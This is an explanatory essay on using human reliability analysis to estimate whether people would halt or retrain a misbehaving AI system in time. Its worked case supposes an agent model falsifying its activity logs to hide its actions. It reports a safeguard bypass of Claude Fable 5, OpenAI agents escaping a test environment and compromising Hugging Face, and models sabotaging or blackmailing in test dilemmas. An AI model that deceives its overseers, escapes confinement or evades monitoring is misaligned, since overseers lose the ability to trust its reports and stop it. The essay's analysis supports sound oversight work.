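# Human reliability analysis of decisions to halt or retrain AI systems

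## What human reliability analysis measures and why it might apply to stopping AI

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying human failures that affect safety and estimating their probability. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power plants, where operators may have to step in when automatic equipment fails. Analysts have since applied it to other industries where major accidents can happen, such as petroleum.

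People who run AI systems can be in a similar position. If a system starts to behave dangerously, someone may need to halt or retrain it. Halting means stopping its operation or training by suspending access, withdrawing permissions or reverting to an earlier version. Retraining means changing the model by further training, then checking that the change worked. The people responsible may act too late or not at all. An HRA would estimate how likely they are to fail to halt or retrain the system in the limited time they have, given that the danger is real.

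HRA usually supplies the human part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a study of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), teaching material for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces estimates that human error was a root cause of 65 to 85 percent of incidents in commercial nuclear power. Such percentages deserve some suspicion because, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper faults in a system that led people to make mistakes.

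### A small event tree

Risk analysts often draw an accident as an event tree, which begins with an initiating event and branches at each point where something could still prevent the accident. Boring and Gertman use the example of a reactor that loses its main feedwater, the flow of water that normally carries away its heat. At the first branch, the reactor either trips (shuts down rapidly, also called a scram) or fails to. A tripped reactor still gives off decay heat, so an emergency feedwater system should start automatically, and one of its three pump trains is enough. If that system fails too, the operators have to begin "feed and bleed" cooling, in which they let hot coolant out through a relief valve while high-pressure pumps push fresh water in. If they don't, the core is damaged. The full tree has more branches and thirteen end states, five of which are core damage.

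Multiplying along a path gives its frequency. Suppose a plant loses main feedwater once in ten years and emergency feedwater fails once in a thousand demands (both figures are made up). In the course's example, the probability that operators fail to start the cooling is 0.006. The path's frequency is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.006, or six in ten million per year. The analyst still has to add the chance that the pumps or valves used for feed and bleed break down.

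The course also gives a second value for the same action in worse circumstances. If the reactor has failed to trip, the probability that operators fail to start the cooling rises nearly sevenfold, from 0.006 to 0.04. An HRA number applies to an action in a particular set of circumstances, and an analyst who uses it for other circumstances has to justify doing so.

"Operators fail to start feed and bleed in time" is a *human failure event*, a failure by people to take a required action by a deadline, which the analyst enters as one event in the risk model. The 0.006 is its *human error probability* (HEP), the probability that the event occurs when the plant needs the action. A *performance shaping factor* is a condition that raises or lowers an HEP, such as stress, training, the quality of procedures or the time available.

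Human failure events include errors of omission, where people leave a required step undone, and errors of commission, where they take a harmful action. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained out of the reactor, but the indicator lights did not show the valve's true position. The operators worried about overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the water injection that the core needed, which was an error of commission. Failing to halt an AI system when a halt is needed is an error of omission, but staff could also make an error of commission, for instance by restoring a suspended model's permissions after a reassuring but uninformative test.

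Before the accident at Three Mile Island, people had also failed to restore a backup system to service, so it was not available when the plant first needed it. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by failing to reconnect a shutdown control that someone had disconnected for testing.

The industry standard that Boring and Gertman cite excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error, so ordinary HRA does not cover someone who sabotages a halt of an AI system. An executive who understands the warning and decides in good faith that stopping would cost too much is harder to classify, because the decision may turn out to be wrong even though it involved no slip or lapse.

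### From THERP to IDHEAS-ECA

The field began with Alan Swain, who described a method for human reliability in reports for the Sandia Corporation in 1963 and 1964. Swain and H. E. Guttmann published the full handbook for the method, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1983. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) calls THERP arguably the first HRA method and notes that analysts still use its numbers. An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small steps, looks up an error rate for each in a table and combines the rates in an event tree. For diagnosis, the analyst uses a curve that relates the chance of failure to the time people have had. Between Swain's early reports and the handbook, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included operator errors in its event trees,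 and human error drew much more attention after Three Mile Island.

THERP suits cases where an operator knows what to do but might do it badly. It is less useful for explaining why a competent crew would convince itself that the wrong action is right. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Error Analysis), introduced in 1996, was designed to address that problem. Its developers wanted to cover errors of commission, including bad decisions, while a reactor is at low power or shut down. An analyst using it looks for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human circumstances that makes the wrong action seem reasonable.

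SPAR-H, published in 2005, added little to the theory but was more convenient to use. The NRC needed a quick way to grade the significance of inspection findings and near-accidents. The analyst fills in a worksheet that multiplies a base error rate by eight performance shaping factors. Most of the common methods take a similar form. Skogstad and colleagues describe them as standard values for types of task, which the analyst then modifies for context.

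The NRC's more recent family of methods is IDHEAS, which includes IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and plant conditions. Analysts use it to examine separately how people could fail at detection, understanding, decision, execution and coordination between teams. That separation looks useful for AI because the engineer who notices a problem may have no power to stop the system, and the executive who has that power may never see the logs. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists the IDHEAS steps in order. The analyst describes the scenario, defines the human failure events, identifies the critical tasks, compares the time needed with the time available (both uncertain), estimates the probability of cognitive failures, adjusts for dependence (how much one failure makes the next more likely) and states the uncertainty.

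### Where a halt would sit in a model of AI risk

A fault in an AI system does limited damage if someone corrects it while correction is still possible. For AI used inside a developer's own organisation, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes the AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The hazard therefore depends partly on a deadline, as it does for reactor operators who have to start feed and bleed.

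A hypothetical case illustrates the correspondence. A company has deployed an agent model, an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. Staff suspect the model of falsifying its activity logs, and the company has 72 hours to suspend it before the damage becomes permanent.

| Place in the event tree | Reactor that loses main feedwater | The worked case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
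| Initiating event | Main feedwater stops | The agent model falsifies its logs |
| Safeguard | Emergency feedwater starts automatically | Automated monitoring spots the false entries and cuts the model's permissions |
| Human action | Operators start feed and bleed | The developer suspends the model within 72 hours |
| Outcome if all of these fail | Core damage | Damage that nobody can undo |

In symbols, the probability of the bad outcome is

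$$P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{safeguard fails} \mid \text{fault}) \times P(\text{no halt in time} \mid \text{fault, safeguard fails})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". HRA estimates only the last factor. How often models falsify logs, and how good the monitoring is, are questions for other kinds of evidence.

AI researchers have included this factor in their models for a decade. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, made a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of conditions that would cause it. Their catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, one of which is that containment fails. They treated each condition as either true or false because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How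 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, place "failure of effective intervention" in a chain that runs from a hazardous process to an existential outcome. They list the probability of successful intervention, given timely detection, as something to study, but they don't estimate it either.

Human reliability matters only if people have time to act. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an irreversible step that takes no time and whose likelihood does not depend on how closely anyone watches. Under those assumptions, closer monitoring and faster reactions do not lower the chance of catastrophe, because the controller learns of the step only when it happens. Only restrictions set before deployment help, such as a compulsory delay on irreversible actions. An HRA of halting would be irrelevant there, but it can estimate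 how reliably people would halt a system when warning signs come before the irreversible step, as they do in the invented case.

Some halts need no human decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. In the event tree, this automatic stop would count as a safeguard. HRA applies when people must stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what overseers need before they can intervene: authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with other overseers. An HRA analyst would recognise most of these as performance shaping factors, though willingness plays a much smaller part in methods designed around operators who already want the reactor to cool down.

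Some safety researchers doubt that this style of analysis suits AI. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that fault trees and standard PRA rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete for complex, computer-intensive systems. Carlucci and colleagues object to event trees because these need an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They also think the probabilities can't be estimated, because there is no accepted way to break the pathways into steps, catastrophic loss of control has never happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature.

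The lack of recorded catastrophes is less of an obstacle to HRA than to a full risk estimate. A human error probability (HEP) is conditional on the need to act, so an analyst can study how people respond to a warning without such a record. The lack of agreed pathways is more serious. The chance of failure can rise nearly sevenfold between two versions of one reactor emergency, so an analyst who cannot describe the AI emergency has little basis for choosing an HEP. An event tree may also be the wrong way to represent a gradual decline with no triggering event.

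### The nearest published work

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have gone furthest in applying probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), as used in the nuclear industry, to general-purpose AI. Conventional PRA relies on parts with known failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided into such parts, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Under their framework, assessors therefore work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to societal harm, and record the assumptions behind every estimate. The estimates are broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities, and a workbook combines them into a report card.

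Bands seem right for a halt decision too, because nobody knows enough to justify a figure like 0.006. But the framework's three methodological advances concern finding hazards, modelling pathways and handling uncertainty. None is a procedure for estimating whether a particular group of people will act by a deadline.

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) combines expert-derived probabilities for threats and barrier failures to estimate a median 12.8 percent chance of losing control, with a 90 percent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. The narrow interval reflects the model's consistency, according to its abstract. It does not measure how much anyone knows about whether people would use an off switch.

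Wen's study of process plants comes closer on the human side, because it combines human error probabilities and AI failure rates in one calculation. Wen uses "AI" unusually broadly, to cover the conventional control, alarm and emergency shutdown systems of an industrial plant. The example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rises too far. Four layers protect it: the control system (which fails with probability 0.01), an operator responding to an alarm (0.1), an automatic safety system (0.01) and, finally, a person who shuts the process down by hand (0.01). Multiplying these probabilities gives an accident probability of one in ten million.

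That last 0.01 matches the study's standard value for a trained person under no stress. That assumption seems optimistic, because a person would use the manual shutdown only after the control system, the alarm response and the automatic safety system had all failed. Wen then repeated the calculation with a Bayesian network, a model that lets the probability of one event depend on others, and included conditions such as fatigue, staffing and time pressure. The accident probability rose to between 7.6 in a million and 1.1 in ten thousand, or roughly 76 to 1,100 times the simple product. Links between failures don't account for all of the increase, since Wen also changed the inputs and took some of them from expert judgement. Still, when a very small probability comes from multiplying a few layers together, it is worth checking how much it changes under less generous assumptions.

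Unlike the separator, an AI model may change from one day to the next, and Wen did not examine controllers based on machine learning. Skogstad and colleagues note that an analysis of how people work with a system can become outdated as the system learns. They see supervisory roles as a good fit for many existing HRA uses, but warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who almost never have to act and must then suddenly take control. However, they have in mind an AI that assists an operator, not one that the operator must stop.

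The same is true of most work that joins the two fields. Xiao and colleagues review systems designed to monitor operators for fatigue or overload and catch their errors. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers how language models could help analysts do HRA. As of December 2026, no published HRA appears to cover every step from defining the decision to estimating the probability that people fail to halt a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models).

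Anyone attempting a human reliability analysis of stopping AI would first need to know whose failure to estimate. Carlucci and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that AI developers publish, along with related documents and regulation, and found an authority to pause, restrict or reroute AI systems but no named person or body to exercise it. Companies may well have assigned the job internally, but an outside analyst cannot yet tell who has it.

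## Define the decision, the decision makers and the deadline

The analyst must define the failure as a human failure event, precisely enough that two people reading the same incident record would agree on whether it happened. "They failed to stop it" is too vague to assign a probability to, so the definition must state who has to act, what cue they act on, what they have to achieve and by when.

*An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) lists what to collect first for nuclear plants: the events leading up to the action, the procedures that apply, the timing of the cues, the time available, the main tasks and the signs that would reveal a mistake. The definition also states what happens if people fail. The method assumes control-room crews who have trained together in fixed roles, so "the operators" is a fairly precise answer to who acts, but AI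 developers have no equivalent crew.

A safety argument can easily skip this step. Google DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own) relied on people overseeing AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind described this oversight only abstractly and asserted that it worked without demonstrating it. An analyst could not estimate how often such oversight fails, because nobody has said what it consists of.

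### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence should trigger it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because it has a red button, anyone may press it, and a bystander can see the hazard without training. Perez argues that for AI agents, the answers are incomplete or divided among several parties.

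His main example is an episode from June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of cyber-defence partners. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told the US government. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

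Accounts of the deadline differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

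An analyst could score that day as a failure or a success, depending on which deadline applies. If the deadline was 2:30 p.m., Anthropic missed it by more than seven hours. But the company finished in under five hours if the clock started with the written directive, which may well count as success for an order that set no later deadline.

The answer also depends on who had the authority to decide. Before the directive, Anthropic was free to choose and kept the models running. Afterwards, it had a legal order to carry out. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) cites a US official as saying that the order came from the Commerce Department. "Anthropic fails to withdraw the model voluntarily" and "Anthropic fails to comply with an order" are different human failure events, and there is no reason to expect similar probabilities for them.

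The parties disagreed about whether a halt was necessary. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of capability. When Anthropic restored access, it acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass. Calculating a human error probability requires assuming that the action was needed. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how reliably people stop a dangerous model, though it does give a decent indication of how quickly a company can take a model offline.

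Perez thinks AI agents make a mismatch between authority and ability likely. Whoever has the legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical means, while the people who notice the danger may have neither. Oil refineries had a similar gap between seeing a hazard and being allowed to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. Under a rule like that, an analyst can distinguish cases where nobody recommends a halt from cases where the person in charge rejects the recommendation.

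### Setting out the worked case

The case of the falsified logs needs the same level of detail. Everything about it is invented, including the times.

A developer sells an agent model that manages customers' servers. The model starts leaving some of its actions out of its activity log, and the automated monitoring misses this. After 24 hours, a customer reports that its own server records show actions that the log omits. The damage becomes permanent 96 hours after the first false entry, when the last clean backups expire. In the notation Xing and colleagues use for reactors, slightly simplified, the time available is the whole window minus the delay before the first cue:

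$$T_{\text{available}} = T_{\text{window}} - T_{\text{delay}} = 96 - 24 = 72 \text{ hours}$$

The time required is the time people need to notice, understand and decide, plus the time they need to carry out the decision. If it exceeds the time available, the action is not feasible.

For a reactor, engineers can often calculate the time available for a decision from physics. With no feedwater, a plant's steam generators boil dry in about 1.5 hours if the plant has run at full power for 18 months, and in about 2 hours if it has run for only one month. An AI developer would rarely have a figure that firm. In a real case, "72 hours" would be somebody's judgement, so the analyst should give a range.

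Splitting the response into stages shows how long each one takes and who has to do what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and describes how each can fail: indicators lag, decision makers freeze, or the action comes at the wrong time. The IDHEAS-ECA stages are slightly finer, which helps when a different team handles each one.

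| Stage | What has to happen in the worked case (invented) | Who does it | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Read the customer's report and confirm the mismatch | On-call engineer | 6 |
| Understanding | Work out whether this is a logging bug or falsification | Safety team | 20 |
| Decision | Order the suspension | Incident lead, or a named deputy | 12 |
| Execution | Revoke the model's credentials and cancel its scheduled tasks | Platform engineers | 6 |
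| Coordination | Pass evidence and orders between teams, and alert customers | All of them | 4 |

The total is 48 hours, which seems to leave a full day to spare. But Xing and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate how long complex tasks take. Interruptions can lengthen a task by 30 to 100 percent, not counting the interruptions themselves. Adding 30 percent brings the total to about 62 hours, and doubling it brings it to 96, a day past the deadline. The analyst should therefore ask how long the slowest competent team would need, as well as the average one.

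The 20 hours for understanding may be the most optimistic entry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A delay that long would use up all 72 hours before anyone at the developer began to decide.

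The definition also needs a test of success that checks more than whether the model is off, because other copies may still be running and a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until ordinary software acts on it. Engineers can therefore cut the model off by revoking that software's credentials, whatever the model produces. In the worked case, the suspension succeeds when every running copy has lost its credentials, the platform engineers have cancelled the model's scheduled tasks, and they have confirmed both from records the model cannot edit.

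Suspending nine copies out of ten counts as failure. This is crude, but it gives the event a yes-or-no answer. Nuclear risk models make the same simplification, treating a valve that should close as having either closed or stayed open.

The human failure event can now be written down:

> Given that the model is falsifying its logs and automated monitoring has not cut its permissions, the developer's staff fail to suspend every running copy within 72 hours of the customer's report.

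Staff can fail in this sense by getting a task wrong, or by doing everything correctly but too slowly.

### Why nobody might give the order

A definition like this can still miss why an order never comes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such reasons, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller must keep a process within safe limits. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for commands that would be dangerous if they were not given, given wrongly, given at the wrong time, stopped too soon or continued too long.

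In the worked case, the incident lead is the controller and the missing command is "suspend the model". The lead learns what the model is doing mainly from activity logs that the model itself writes. A lead who reads them carefully and follows the rules could reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong. Failures elsewhere in the loop could also leave the model running. The customer's report might sit in a support queue until the deadline has passed, or the credential system might fail to carry out the lead's order.

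STPA doesn't produce probabilities, but here it helps the analyst correct the definition before estimating any. If the definition had named the activity log as the cue, the analyst would have estimated how well people respond to a signal that the model can suppress. The customer's own records are a better cue because they don't come from the log, although an agent that manages the servers might be able to alter them too.

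Barrett and colleagues confined their framework to a simple control loop in normal operation. They left out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify their own training, so the framework applies less well to a model that runs as many interacting copies.

### Retraining is a separate event

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time overseers, who halt or override a system, from developers, who study its behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain it. These may be different people working from different evidence, so the analysis should use separate human failure events for halting and retraining decisions.

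The June episode shows the difference in speed. Anthropic suspended its models within hours but did not make Fable available again until July 1, 19 days later, even though the repair did not involve retraining it. Anthropic instead trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

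Retraining the model itself can take more work than a quick patch. Going back to an earlier version discards the training done since, and safety tests of the old model may not apply to the retrained one. A developer that has just finished a model therefore has a reason to prefer the patch, even when it won't reach the fault.

It is also harder to tell whether retraining has worked. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to stop misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as chances to sabotage research or blackmail someone. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations much like the test cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Adding the AI's ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

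Despite those numbers, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on a different dataset, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, produced equally good test results with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

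In the worked case, the developer could train the model on thousands of examples of honest log entries, find no more falsification in its tests, and put back into service a model that still hides its actions in other ways. Retraining should count as successful only if the fault is also absent in situations unlike the training examples. The human failure event is an error of commission in which staff restore the model's permissions without testing it in such situations, and the fault is still there. If staff run these tests properly but the tests miss the fault, the failure is technical and belongs elsewhere in the event tree.

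An analyst also shouldn't assume that a repair will last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from training on documents about Claude's principles, and on stories of AIs behaving well, survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a related approach on another model tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and documents differed, but they show that a first attempt at retraining could fail even if everyone involved does their job.

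### When halting is the right decision

One objection to this approach is that HRA was developed for tasks with a known correct action, such as starting feed and bleed when a reactor's other cooling has failed. With a suspicious AI model, competent people may disagree about whether to halt at all. If the analyst decides which choice was correct by looking at what happened later, a reckless choice that happened to turn out well counts as good judgement.

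Defining the correct action by the evidence available at the time avoids this problem. That evidence has to include whatever ordinary checks would have produced before the deadline. Otherwise, a company could improve its record by skipping those checks.

Let *p* be the probability, on that evidence, that the danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of a needless halt and *L* the loss that a halt would avoid if the danger is real. Halting wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, and carrying on incurs *L* with probability *p*. Halting has the lower expected cost when

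$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

In the worked case, suppose a needless suspension would cost 10 million dollars in refunds and lost business, and a justified one would avoid a loss of 1 billion. The threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If each alarm had a 1 percent chance of being real, the company would roughly break even by halting every time. Over a hundred alarms, it would lose about 990 million dollars on the 99 false ones and save 1 billion on the real one.

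The inputs are debatable. A justified halt also costs money, so *L* should be the damage avoided minus that cost. If suspending the model would prevent only half the damage, *L* falls to 500 million dollars and the threshold rises to about 2 percent. The choice of whose losses to count matters even more. A company that counted only the 50 million dollars of damage it would bear itself would set its threshold at 10/60, or about 17 percent. An analyst who cares about harm to the public should use the public's losses and state that choice.

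The formula also helps to locate disagreements. Much of Anthropic's argument in June 2026 concerned *L*. If other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, withdrawing Fable would prevent very little harm, and the threshold would be high even if the bypass certainly worked. The government evidently thought *L* was larger.

The incident lead can also wait. The formula compares halting with carrying on past the deadline, but in the worked case the damage isn't permanent until hour 72. Waiting a few hours for the safety team's findings could be sensible if the model does little harm in the meantime. Since execution takes 6 hours, the latest the lead can order a halt is hour 66, or hour 60 if execution takes twice as long as planned. By then the lead should halt if the chance of real danger is above 1 percent. The customer's report alone might justify that, well before the safety team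 has ruled out a bug.

Sometimes the model really is dangerous but the evidence never reaches the threshold. Staff who carry on have then made no error by this definition, yet nobody has stopped the model. A risk estimate has to include both possibilities. If staff never halt below the threshold, then, given a real fault that the automatic safeguard has missed,

$$P(\text{no halt in time}) = P(\text{evidence too weak}) + P(\text{evidence strong enough}) \times \text{HEP}$$

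where the HEP is the probability that staff fail to halt in time despite strong enough evidence. Leaving out the first term would make a developer with poor monitoring look safer than it is. The worked case assumes that the customer's report and the checks that follow it put the probability of danger above 1 percent in good time, so the first term is zero and only the HEP remains.

### When an action earns no credit

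Before estimating an HEP, a nuclear analyst checks whether the action deserves any credit. Xing and colleagues require enough time, enough staff, a usable cue, working and accessible equipment, and suitable procedures and training. If the action fails any of these checks, the analyst sets the HEP to 1.0, treating failure as certain. Analysts normally don't model an action as a way to prevent an accident if it has no procedure or operators never practise it.

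The rule has exceptions. Under the industry standard, analysts can credit a recovery action that lacks a procedure or training if they can justify the omission. Analysts can also credit unwritten routine skills after walking or talking through the action or checking how the plant already assesses it.

Suppose the developer in the worked case had no written procedure for suspending a model and had never rehearsed one. Its engineers probably revoke credentials every week, so carrying out a suspension might qualify as a routine skill. But ordering the suspension of a commercial product because of a discrepancy in its logs would not qualify, so the HEP would be 1.0 regardless of the staff's ability.

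Real developers might not do much better under this rule. Perez found that no frontier developer's published framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Companies may have internal procedures, so an outside analyst who enters 1.0 is recording a lack of evidence, not predicting certain failure. Anthropic took Fable and Mythos offline within hours, which supports some credit for execution. But outsiders reported the problem and the government ordered the withdrawal, so the case supports no credit for detection, understanding or decision.

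To pass this check, the hypothetical developer needs a written procedure that covers suspected misconduct by a model and names the incident lead and a deputy. We assume that it has one and that staff rehearse a suspension once a year, but always in response to a simulated outage, never to falsified logs. This barely justifies an HEP below 1.0. A strict reviewer could still refuse credit for the decision because nobody has practised suspending a model that appears to be working normally.

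## Estimate whether people will recognise the problem in time

In the worked case, the incident lead has no reason to suspend the model until somebody realises that it may be falsifying its logs. Staff might take too long to realise this, or they might settle on a wrong explanation and stop looking. HRA has well-established ways to estimate the chance that staff are too slow, but it is weaker at estimating the chance that they settle on a wrong explanation, which is probably the bigger danger with an AI system.

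### THERP's diagnosis curve

To use THERP's curve, an analyst mainly needs to know how long the operators have had since a clear signal that something was wrong. Guttmann and Swain, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, tabulate the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event correctly:

| Time since the signal | Probability of failure (median) | Upper bound |
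|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 1,500 minutes (about a day) | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |

The upper bound is the 95th percentile, which is the median multiplied by an error factor. The error factor is 10 for times from 10 to 30 minutes, and 30 for times of an hour or more. An analyst can use the upper bound for a crew with little experience of the event. The probabilities are for the whole crew. The analyst then adds the chance that the crew diagnoses the event correctly but carries out the response badly.

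Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. After the first hour, the next 24 hours make it only another ten times less likely.

The worked case allows 72 hours, or 4,320 minutes, so it lies beyond the end of the table. An analyst could simply use the last value, 1 in 100,000. Another option is to extend the last part of the curve, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

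$$\text{slope} = \frac{\log_{10}(0.00001/0.0001)}{\log_{10}(1500/60)} \approx -0.715$$

$$P(72\text{ hours}) \approx 0.00001 \times \left(\frac{4320}{1500}\right)^{-0.715} \approx 0.000005$$

This implies that staff would fail to recognise falsified logs in about one in 200,000 such incidents, which is not credible.

Even for reactors, the curve has little support at long times. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) describes the curve as essentially its creators' expert judgement, and describes its validation beyond about 60 minutes as doubtful given the data they had. The value for one day is therefore already an extrapolation, and a value for three days extrapolates further.

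The curve also assumes a clear alarm, a trained crew and a known set of faults, and the worked case has none of these. *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains that the clock starts when operators notice that something abnormal is happening. The developer's staff have only a customer's report that two sets of records disagree. An engineer could read the report on time but file it as a routine discrepancy, and THERP's clock would never start.

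Reactor operators practise emergencies in simulators and have written procedures for telling one fault from another. The hypothetical developer's staff have rehearsed only outages and have no comparable list of the ways a model can misbehave. Most engineers would suspect broken logging software long before they suspected the model of deceit.

Using the upper bound doesn't solve this, because the method still treats time as the main influence on diagnosis. The NRC evaluation points out that time may matter very little if the cues people need don't exist. Suppose that in 1 percent of incidents the evidence points everyone to the wrong explanation and nothing turns up to correct it. Then, however long staff have, the probability of failure can't fall below 0.01, which is a thousand times the table's value for a day.

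Something similar can happen with trained crews. In one simulated event that Kim and colleagues analysed, all nine crews failed to reach the correct diagnosis within 100 minutes, although the curve gives a probability of failure of about 7 in 100,000 for that time. The curve can therefore badly mislead an analyst about a particular event, though results from one difficult event can't show that it is wrong on average.

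### Comparing the time required with the time available

A more direct approach is to estimate how long these particular people would need. The time required is uncertain, so the analyst gives it a probability distribution and finds the chance that it exceeds the time available:

$$P(\text{too slow}) = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}})$$

Analysts often model diagnosis time with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It excludes negative times and allows for a few cases that take far longer than usual. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, fitted lognormal curves to the diagnosis times of reactor crews in a simulator.

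In the worked case, the plan allowed 26 hours for detection and understanding together. If the median time required for recognition is assumed to be 24 hours, staff would need longer than that in half of all such incidents. The analyst also needs an error factor to describe the spread. An error factor of 3 puts the 95th percentile at 72 hours, and one of 5 puts it at 120 hours.

The first step is to convert the error factor (EF) into σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

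$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(\text{EF})}{1.645}$$

The next step is to find how many standard deviations separate the deadline from the median:

$$z = \frac{\ln(72/24)}{\sigma} = \frac{1.099}{\sigma}$$

The chance of exceeding 72 hours is the area under the bell curve to the right of *z*. With an error factor of 3, σ is 1.099/1.645 = 0.668 and *z* is 1.645, so the chance is 5 percent. With an error factor of 5, σ is 1.609/1.645 = 0.978 and *z* is 1.12, so the chance is about 13 percent.

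Both results are thousands of times higher than the THERP value, but they are still optimistic because they allow all 72 hours for recognition. The later stages of the plan need 22 hours, which leaves 50 for recognition. If 50 replaces 72 in the formula, the chance of recognising the problem too late rises to about 14 percent with an error factor of 3 and 23 percent with an error factor of 5.

The analyst still has to justify the median and the error factor. Asking experienced staff how hard the problem would be to spot may not help much. Weston and colleagues planned to group events by how difficult instructors and operators judged them to be, but dropped the idea because the ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the time crews took.

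A developer could get a better estimate from records of how long its staff took to explain earlier discrepancies between a model's logs and other records. Most of those discrepancies were presumably ordinary bugs, so the analyst should expect staff to take longer to identify falsification.

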